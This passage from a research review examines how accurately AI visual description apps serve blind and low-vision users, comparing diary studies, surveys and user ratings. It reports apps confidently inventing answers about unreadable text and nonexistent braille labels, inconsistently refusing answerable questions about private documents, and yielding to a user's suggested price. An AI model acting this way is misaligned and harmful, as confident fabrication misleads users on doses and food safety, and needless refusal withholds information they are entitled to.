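The researchers also suspect that training models on people's ratings of their answers contributes to wrong descriptions. Raters may prefer a plausible, helpful-sounding answer to an admission of uncertainty, so the model learns to guess. This explanation would fit the errors in the diaries, but the researchers couldn't test it because they used only one model. A test would need two versions of a model that differed only in this training.

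### The 77 questions left out

Participants asked 626 questions, and the researchers judged 77 of them (12.3%) unanswerable for reasons such as the photo being too blurred or too close up. That is less than half the share in VizWiz. VisionPal's users may have had better cameras, and they had heard a description of the photo before they asked. The two studies also judged answerability differently.

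VisionPal should have declined all 77 questions, but Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues do not report how many it did decline. They say only that when text was unreadable, it gave confident-sounding answers instead of declining.

If VisionPal declined all 77, it gave false information in reply to 19.5% of all 626 questions and responded properly to 62.0%. If it made up an answer every time, it gave false or unsupported information in reply to 31.8% and responded properly to 49.7%. The remark about unreadable text suggests that the second case is closer to the truth, at least for labels and letters.

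Some participants described what they would have liked to hear instead. Two said the app should have warned them when a receipt was upside down and told them how to fix it, for instance by keeping the phone still and turning the receipt. Another wanted the app to ask what he was trying to see and then guide him until it was in the middle of the picture.

### What the wrong answers looked like

Most of the reported errors were small and specific. One participant asked for a seat number on a plane and got the wrong one, which caused confusion during boarding. The researchers also report a wrong address and wrong medication doses, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg. Either dose would sound normal to a listener, and a blind user may have no other way to check it, whereas a sighted reader can look back at the packet. The study's only safeguard was an instruction not to rely on the app alone for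 critical decisions.

VisionPal repeatedly got cooking instructions wrong. It gave participants incorrect temperatures, times and portion sizes, and sometimes left out a step or the cooking time. These errors are hard to catch because every number it gave was plausible for the food.

Another participant asked if there was any blue mould on a piece of cheese. VisionPal answered that none was visible, but a friend nearby could see mould. The report does not make clear whether the mould was in the photo. If it was on the underside, the answer was accurate for the photo but still dangerous for the person about to eat the cheese. To answer such a question safely, a system has to add that the photo shows only one side and ask for a photo of the other.

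Some answers included things that did not exist. A man trying to change his printer's ink cartridge asked VisionPal for an explanation suited to a blind person. The answer described braille labels on the cartridges, but he could feel that there were none and challenged it. His request may have prompted the invention, because braille labels are what a helpful explanation for a blind person would include.

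Errors about position were also common. VisionPal misplaced a button on a car stereo when a participant wanted to change the volume. On a plane, another participant asked for the order of the buttons above his seat. The answer was wrong, but he said it still helped him begin to make sense of the panel. Scoring each answer against the photo does not capture this partial benefit.

In other cases the model did not invent anything but missed details the participant needed. One participant photographed the noticeboard in her office break room. VisionPal recognised flyers, notices and a map but couldn't read them at that distance, so she still did not know what they said. A closer photo might have solved the problem, but she would have had to know which notice to photograph.

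The published cases can't be used to estimate how often each kind of error occurred. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues do not report separate counts for doses, addresses or cooking times, and they probably chose the examples because they were striking. The 122 answers with false information range from a wrong dose to a misjudged shade of grey.

### Refusals over private content

VisionPal refused to answer 59 answerable questions. Of these, 28 were about text, mostly because the model treated the content as sensitive, and 15 were about identifying people or objects. The app had no rules about private information, so the refusals came from how OpenAI had built the model.

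The refusals were inconsistent. VisionPal read a letter about salary payments aloud in full for one participant but refused to read similar personal details for another. It refused one participant's repeated questions about gender or eye colour, while two others learned about their own appearance without difficulty. Another participant typed "Discord a man there" by mistake when he wanted a man described, and VisionPal did not refuse the misspelled request.

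Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues conclude that the outcome depended on the request, its wording and the composition of the photo. A user therefore can't learn a rule such as "it won't read letters". It makes sense to rephrase a refused question and try again, but someone who accepts the refusal will miss information that the app would have provided.

These refusals did not make the answers more accurate. Refusing raises accuracy on the answered questions when a system refuses those it would probably get wrong. VisionPal refused to read some legible text because it was private, but answered questions about text that nobody could read. If it had answered the 59 refused questions as accurately as the others, it would have given correct answers to about 64% of all 549 questions instead of 56.6%, and false information on about 25% instead of 22.2%.

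The refusals also affected a need for privacy that BLV people have reported since the pilot, when participants used Seeing AI for matters they wanted to keep to themselves. When a tool won't read a payslip or a prescription, the alternative is often to show it to a sighted person. Participants would have accepted hedged answers, and the woman who met several refusals said she would have preferred a best guess with a caveat.

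Curated test sets would mostly have missed this problem because privacy filters like VizWiz's remove many of the photos VisionPal was likely to refuse.

### No comparable study of a newer model

No published diary or field study seems to have checked the accuracy of a model newer than GPT-4o on photos that blind and low-vision people took for their own purposes. Several studies from 2026 are similar but differ in an important respect.

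Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues ran a ten-day diary study with Be My AI. After three lightly structured days, participants used the app as they liked, but each had to submit at least 25 interactions and try different ways of guiding it. The study was about how blind users control a conversation, so it does not provide error rates for any model.

*ViDscribe* (2026) introduces a tool for customising spoken descriptions of online videos and asking questions about them. Eight blind people used it to watch at least ten minutes of video a day for at least five days, wherever they liked. The two researchers went back to the point in the video where each question came up and checked the answer against the picture. The 2026 diary study used the same kind of accuracy check, but online videos usually lack the blur and bad framing of a blind person's photo of a label.

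In *Audo-Sight* (2026), eight legally blind people compared the Audo-Sight assistant with GPT-5 without knowing which was which. They preferred Audo-Sight's guidance in 62% of responses and GPT-5's in 15%. But they asked their questions as if they were in a given environment, and their preferences do not show which answers were true.

Tests on recorded videos suggest that newer models may be better at handling questions that don't fit the scene. In VIABench, the set of first-person videos described earlier, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were generally better than open models at rejecting or correcting such questions. A blind user can easily ask one, for example about a button that the appliance in front of her doesn't have. GPT-4o's invented braille labels are a similar failure, but nobody has asked a newer model the same question about the same printer.

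Researchers could test a current model without recruiting anyone by sending it the VisionPal photos and questions and scoring its answers with the same rubric. This would work best for the first question in each of the 375 conversations, about 60% of all questions. Later questions often respond to something GPT-4o said and might make no sense after a different answer. Even the first question depends partly on GPT-4o's description, since a better description might have made it unnecessary. Privacy is also an obstacle, because some entries contain sensitive material that participants may not have agreed to share with another company.

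## Why users' ratings and measured accuracy come apart

VisionPal, the app in the 2026 diary study, gave false information in response to 22% of the answerable questions, but participants were dissatisfied with only 7% of the uses they rated. In the 2024 study, some participants gave good marks to descriptions that were plainly wrong. Users rate whether an answer seemed right and whether they could use it, neither of which measures accuracy.

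### Ratings in the two diary studies

Participants' ratings after each use were much higher in the second study.

| | 2024 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Rated entries | 316 | 446 |
| Average satisfaction | 2.76 out of 5 | 4.13 out of 5 |
| Dissatisfied (1 or 2) | 51% | 7% |
| Satisfied (4 or 5) | 38% | 73% |
| Average trust | 2.43 out of 4 | 3.76 out of 5 |
| Lowest trust rating ("not at all") | 32% | 3% |

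The satisfaction averages are directly comparable. Converted to the older trust scale, the 2026 trust average is 3.07, still well above 2.43. Better descriptions probably explain much of the rise in both ratings, but VisionPal's users could also ask questions, which the 2024 app did not allow.

At the closing interviews, the 16 participants in Gonzalez and colleagues' study gave the 2024 app overall ratings that averaged 3.6 for satisfaction and 3.9 for trust on a seven-point scale. Converted to the diary scales, these are about 2.7 out of 5 and 2.45 out of 4, almost the same as the averages from the participants' daily diaries.

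### Poor descriptions that people could still use

One participant in the 2024 study photographed a church pew to find out what was on it. The app described a wooden cabinet with white devices on it. She rated the description 4 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3 out of 4 for trust. Because she knew she was in a church, she worked out that the white things on the wooden shelf were probably paper and concluded that they were sermon notes.

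Participants also disagreed about what makes a description satisfying, so the same description could please one person and annoy another. Some wanted the app to report everything it detected, including details it was unsure of, while others needed only enough to identify the object.

Accuracy still mattered. In the 2024 regressions, participants gave significantly higher satisfaction and trust ratings to descriptions that the researchers had scored as more accurate. This held whether the model also included the person's goal or the place. Gonzalez and colleagues report test statistics for the link, but not how many rating points each step in accuracy was worth. A standard formula gives a rough idea of its strength:

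share of variation explained = *t*² / (*t*² + *df*)

Here *t* is the test statistic and *df*, which measures how much independent information the data contain, was probably about 300. In the models that included goals, *t* was 11.4 for trust and 9.4 for satisfaction. Accuracy therefore explains about 30% of the variation in trust and 23% of the variation in satisfaction that remains after allowing for goals and personal rating habits. The true shares may be higher, because a three-point score measures accuracy only coarsely.

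Participants gave higher ratings when they were testing the app, with a model-estimated average satisfaction of 3.62 out of 5, although the descriptions in those entries were hardly more accurate than the rest. Someone testing an app on a familiar object loses nothing if the description is bad.

The link between accuracy and ratings is probably weaker for VLMs. More than a third of the 2024 descriptions did not match the photo at all, and users who knew what they had photographed would have noticed many of those errors, but a wrong cooking time is much harder to notice.

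### False answers that people did not notice

In the 2026 study, low ratings often came from participants who had some way of knowing the right answer. The man who got the wrong seat number on a plane rated his satisfaction 1 out of 5. Without his friend there, the man with the mouldy cheese might have trusted the app's answer.

A rough calculation suggests that participants missed many of the false answers. They asked about 1.7 questions per conversation, so the 122 answers with false information probably came from at least 70 conversations. About a fifth of all diary entries had no completed survey, which leaves about 57 rated conversations with a false answer. Only 26 surveys gave either of the two lowest trust ratings. Even if all 26 were for these conversations, participants would have rated more than half of the 57 at least "somewhat trustworthy".

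Some of those ratings may have been reasonable, because participants rated the whole interaction, including the opening description, which was usually right. Someone might also have noticed one wrong answer and still found the rest useful. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues break the ratings down by goal and place, but not by whether the answers were correct, so we can't tell from the diaries how often people trusted a false answer.

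In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) had blind participants use a prototype that recognised common foods, such as soda, crisps and canned goods. Participants noticed only about half of its errors, even after repeated attempts, according to a summary by Garg and colleagues. One possible reason is that many of the products had similar shapes and sizes. People would probably notice fewer errors when an AI misreads small print, since touch gives no clue to what a label says.

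How people check an answer depends on the task. The 11 blind users of Be My AI whom Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues studied often checked an object's location by reaching for it or using a cane, but they checked text less often and generally accepted it if it matched their expectations. One assumed that the app would not invent text on a package. Yet nearly half of VisionPal's answers about text contained false information. Be My AI's error rate may differ, but its users had few ways to find out.

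Participants were more careful with medicine labels and medical reports, which they preferred to check with a sighted person or several AI tools. A second AI tool is a weaker check than a person if both tools run on the same or similar models, because they may make the same mistake. Asking the same tool again has a similar weakness, but one participant checked colours this way and felt more confident when the answer stayed the same.

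Challenging an answer can also mislead users. Be My AI gave one participant a price of $699.90 for a dog bed. He asked whether the price was $69.99, and the app changed its answer. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues could not tell whether the new answer came from rereading the tag or from his suggestion.

Trust can also grow while errors go unnoticed. One VisionPal participant gradually stopped checking its answers because they had so often been accurate. Suppose a tool is wrong 10% of the time and its user notices half of the errors, so she catches a mistake in 5% of uses. In her first 20 uses, the tool will make two mistakes on average, but the chance that she catches none is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. More than a third of such users would therefore have noticed no mistakes when deciding whether to keep checking.

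### Why complaints and thumbs-up buttons undercount errors

A company could try to estimate its tool's accuracy from user feedback. Be My AI has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons at the end of each chat. Suppose one user in ten presses a button, and people choose thumbs-down only when they notice an error. The table compares two invented tools, each giving 1,000 answers. The newer tool makes fewer errors, but its errors are more believable.

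| | Older tool | Newer tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 150 |
| Errors that users notice | 100 | 30 |
| Errors that users miss | 100 | 120 |
| Thumbs-down | 10 | 3 |
| Thumbs-up | 90 | 97 |
| Approval | 90% | 97% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 85% |

Complaints fall by 70%, although errors fall by only 25%. The number of errors that users miss goes up, from 100 to 120. Under these assumptions:

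approval = 1 − (error rate × share of errors noticed)

Users' approval ratings match a tool's accuracy only if users notice every error. Ratings rise when the tool makes fewer mistakes, but also when its mistakes become harder to notice, and the company cannot tell from the ratings which of these happened.

Users who notice an error may be annoyed and so more likely to rate the description. If they are three times as likely as other users to do so, the older tool gets 30 thumbs-down and 90 thumbs-up. The tool's approval is then 75%, lower than its true accuracy. Approval can therefore be higher or lower than accuracy, but users never complain about errors they miss.

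Users may also rate descriptions too highly out of politeness. In the laboratory session, Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues asked participants to type short feedback such as "helpful" or "not helpful" while using Be My AI to find an exit door. Eight gave positive feedback, though some of them had not found the description helpful enough. One wrote "helpful" even though she could not find the door from the app's answers alone. The researchers suggest that participants may have wanted to stay positive about the technology they were testing.

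A single thumbs-up or thumbs-down at the end of a chat covers every answer in it. If the first answer was right and the third was wrong, developers can't tell which one the user had in mind. Some participants solved this by adding a reason to their feedback, which gives developers much more information.

### What users report in surveys

In March 2025, Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 BLV people who regularly used AI tools. Most used the tools to identify products at least weekly. Respondents ranked missing information as the most frequent error, but this ranking reflects what users notice as well as what the tools get wrong. A person who wants the colour name of a lipstick knows at once if the caption omits it, but may never find out if the caption gives the wrong one.

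More than half of the respondents said they rarely or never checked product captions with a sighted person. Respondents sometimes caught errors late. One person learned that a lotion was the wrong variety only when someone mentioned the white marks it had left on their skin. Another suspected a misread prescription because the medicine was taking too long to run out, and called the pharmacy.

Over 45% of respondents said they relied only on AI, always or most of the time, to read medicine labels, despite warnings from several of the tools. The figure was 69% for food labels and 28% for expiry dates. When asked about safety in general, 53% leaned towards human help. Respondents weren't necessarily acting against their own judgement, because the 39 who mostly relied on AI alone for medicine labels and the 46 who preferred human help for safety could be almost entirely different people.

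The American Foundation for the Blind surveyed a wider group in 2025. Hanuschock and Silverman analysed answers from 622 users of AI visual descriptions, of whom 290 were blind or had low vision, 168 were sighted people with other disabilities and 164 had no disability. The foundation published the analysis in August 2026.

Among blind and low-vision users, 93% used the descriptions to read text, 78% to describe photos, 78% to describe scenes and 76% to get details about objects, such as what was in a can. About half (51%) used them every day, compared with 9% of sighted users.

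Of the 622 users, 8% rated the descriptions extremely accurate, 57% mostly accurate, 29% somewhat accurate and 1% not at all accurate. Disabled users, most of whom were blind or had low vision, gave slightly better ratings than people without disabilities. But "mostly accurate" could mean 95% correct to one person and 70% to another, and a single rating covers both easy and hard tasks.

BLV users were also the most likely to report harm. Sixty-one of them (21%) said an AI mistake had hurt them, compared with 9% of each of the two sighted groups. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that BLV users can't check the output by eye and sometimes use it for more serious matters, such as medical and financial documents.

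Frequency of use is another likely reason. Someone who uses a tool every day has many more chances to encounter a harmful mistake than someone who uses it once a month. The 21% is a share of people, so it does not show that each description is riskier for BLV users.

The examples in the report are errors that people caught. One person used AI to help with tax forms and found serious mistakes after checking with a human. Another asked for the directions on a tube of skin medicine, and the AI said to chew four tablets twice a day. Someone given a plausible but wrong instruction, such as applying the cream twice a day instead of once, might never have noticed the error or reported it in the survey. The 21% therefore probably misses some people who were harmed by an error but didn't know it was the cause.

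### Accurate descriptions that do not help

A description can be true but lack the information the user needs. Xie and colleagues collected many such cases from interviews with 14 users of Be My AI and from 50 of its descriptions, 28 of which came from social media. They chose cases to understand how people use the tool, so the examples do not show how common each problem is.

One user sent a photo of eggs in a frying pan. Be My AI described the eggs and their surroundings in detail, but the user had to ask whether there were any bits of shell in the pan. When another user photographed a thermostat, the app recognised it but did not give the current setting or explain how to change it.

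A third user wanted to find the centre piece of a nine-piece puzzle. Be My AI read the instructions on the box correctly and said that the centre piece was square. Several of the pieces were square, so she asked a family member. A coder would mark the answer as true, and perhaps as correct, since it gave more information about the piece.

Advice about photos can fail in the same way if it doesn't tell users what to do next. Be My AI told one user that her picture was blurry and asked her to put the label in the frame, but she didn't know how to do that. Another user recalled a sighted helper telling her to turn on the lights, and thought an AI would only have said that the room was dark.

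Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues found a related problem. Be My AI's users could not send a question with their first photo, so they had to hear a general description before asking for what they wanted. Six of the 11 participants considered this a critical limitation. One participant who was looking for her TV remote would have preferred to hear only that it was not in the picture, so she could quickly take another.

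Correct locations could also be hard to use. The app often described where things were within the photo, such as at the top left. Some participants wanted directions relative to their own hand or body, and others relative to a familiar object such as a laptop.

Participants nevertheless reported that most uses succeeded. Of the 363 diary interactions, 286 (79%) were fairly short and met the person's goal, 53 (15%) failed, and 24 (7%) were long exchanges with mixed results. The failures had three main causes:

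- The photo did not show the information or showed it too poorly to read, often because the text was on a bottle or other package. Taking more photos solved 66% of these cases.
- The request was beyond what the app could do. It would not estimate the size of a sofa or the depth of snow, and it referred people who wanted advice about medicines to a professional.
- The model made an error. It gave February 2024 as the expiry date of a bag of salad, which the participant knew could not be that old.

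The participants judged success themselves, so a wrong answer could count as a success if they missed the error. The researchers found a few cases where people had accepted wrong answers, mostly about complicated layouts such as microwave control panels and washing machine knobs. The 79% therefore measures how often people felt they had got what they wanted.

This is almost certainly the University of Maryland study that Mirchandani (2026) reported in October in *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles*. The university and the app are the same, and so is the finding that Be My AI often gave long answers instead of the specific information people needed. The news story is therefore not separate evidence about the tool.

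### What users can judge

Only the person who took a photo knows what she wanted to find out, what she already knew and how much time she had. In the Be My AI study, one participant, who had lost his sight later in life, wanted to know the exact shade of blue of his clothes, while another, who had been blind from birth, needed only the basic colour. Sighted coders could confirm that "blue" was true for both photos, but they couldn't know that it was enough for only one participant.

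Users also have a good general sense of what goes wrong. Respondents to the survey by Garg and colleagues rated bad framing (3.54 out of 4) and blur (3.50) as the most damaging flaws, and rotation (3.13) as less damaging. The experiment on product photos likewise found that, of these three flaws, rotation reduced the odds of a correct description the least. Users had much more trouble diagnosing a particular photo. Only six of the 86 respondents were very or extremely confident that they would know why a tool had rejected a photo.

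Ratings can also reflect things that accuracy doesn't measure, such as effort and privacy. One VisionPal user complained that getting all the information felt like "pulling teeth", though she reported no other problem. In the survey, 56% of respondents said they would mostly or always use only AI when personal privacy mattered most. A tool that makes a few more mistakes than a neighbour may still be the better choice for someone reading a letter about her health.

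These are good reasons to let BLV people decide whether an answer was relevant and worth the effort, but a rating is evidence that the answer was true only if the person had some way of checking. Researchers could ask "Did you check this answer, and how?" in a diary survey, then analyse ratings of checked and unchecked answers separately. Even a checked answer might be wrong if the person checked it by asking the same app another question.

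Trust ratings become more useful when researchers pair them with their own check of each answer against the photo. If trust means a willingness to act on a description, as in the 2024 study, the share of answers that are both false and trusted indicates how often users risk acting on an error:

risk = error rate × share of false answers that users trust

Suppose one tool is wrong 10% of the time and always sounds certain, so users trust 90% of its false answers. They risk acting on an error in 9% of uses. A second tool is wrong 15% of the time but warns users when it is unsure. They trust only 40% of its false answers, which lowers the risk to 6%. The second tool has the worse accuracy score and might well get lower satisfaction ratings, but its users would act on fewer errors. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues already have the ratings and coded answers needed to estimate this risk for VisionPal.
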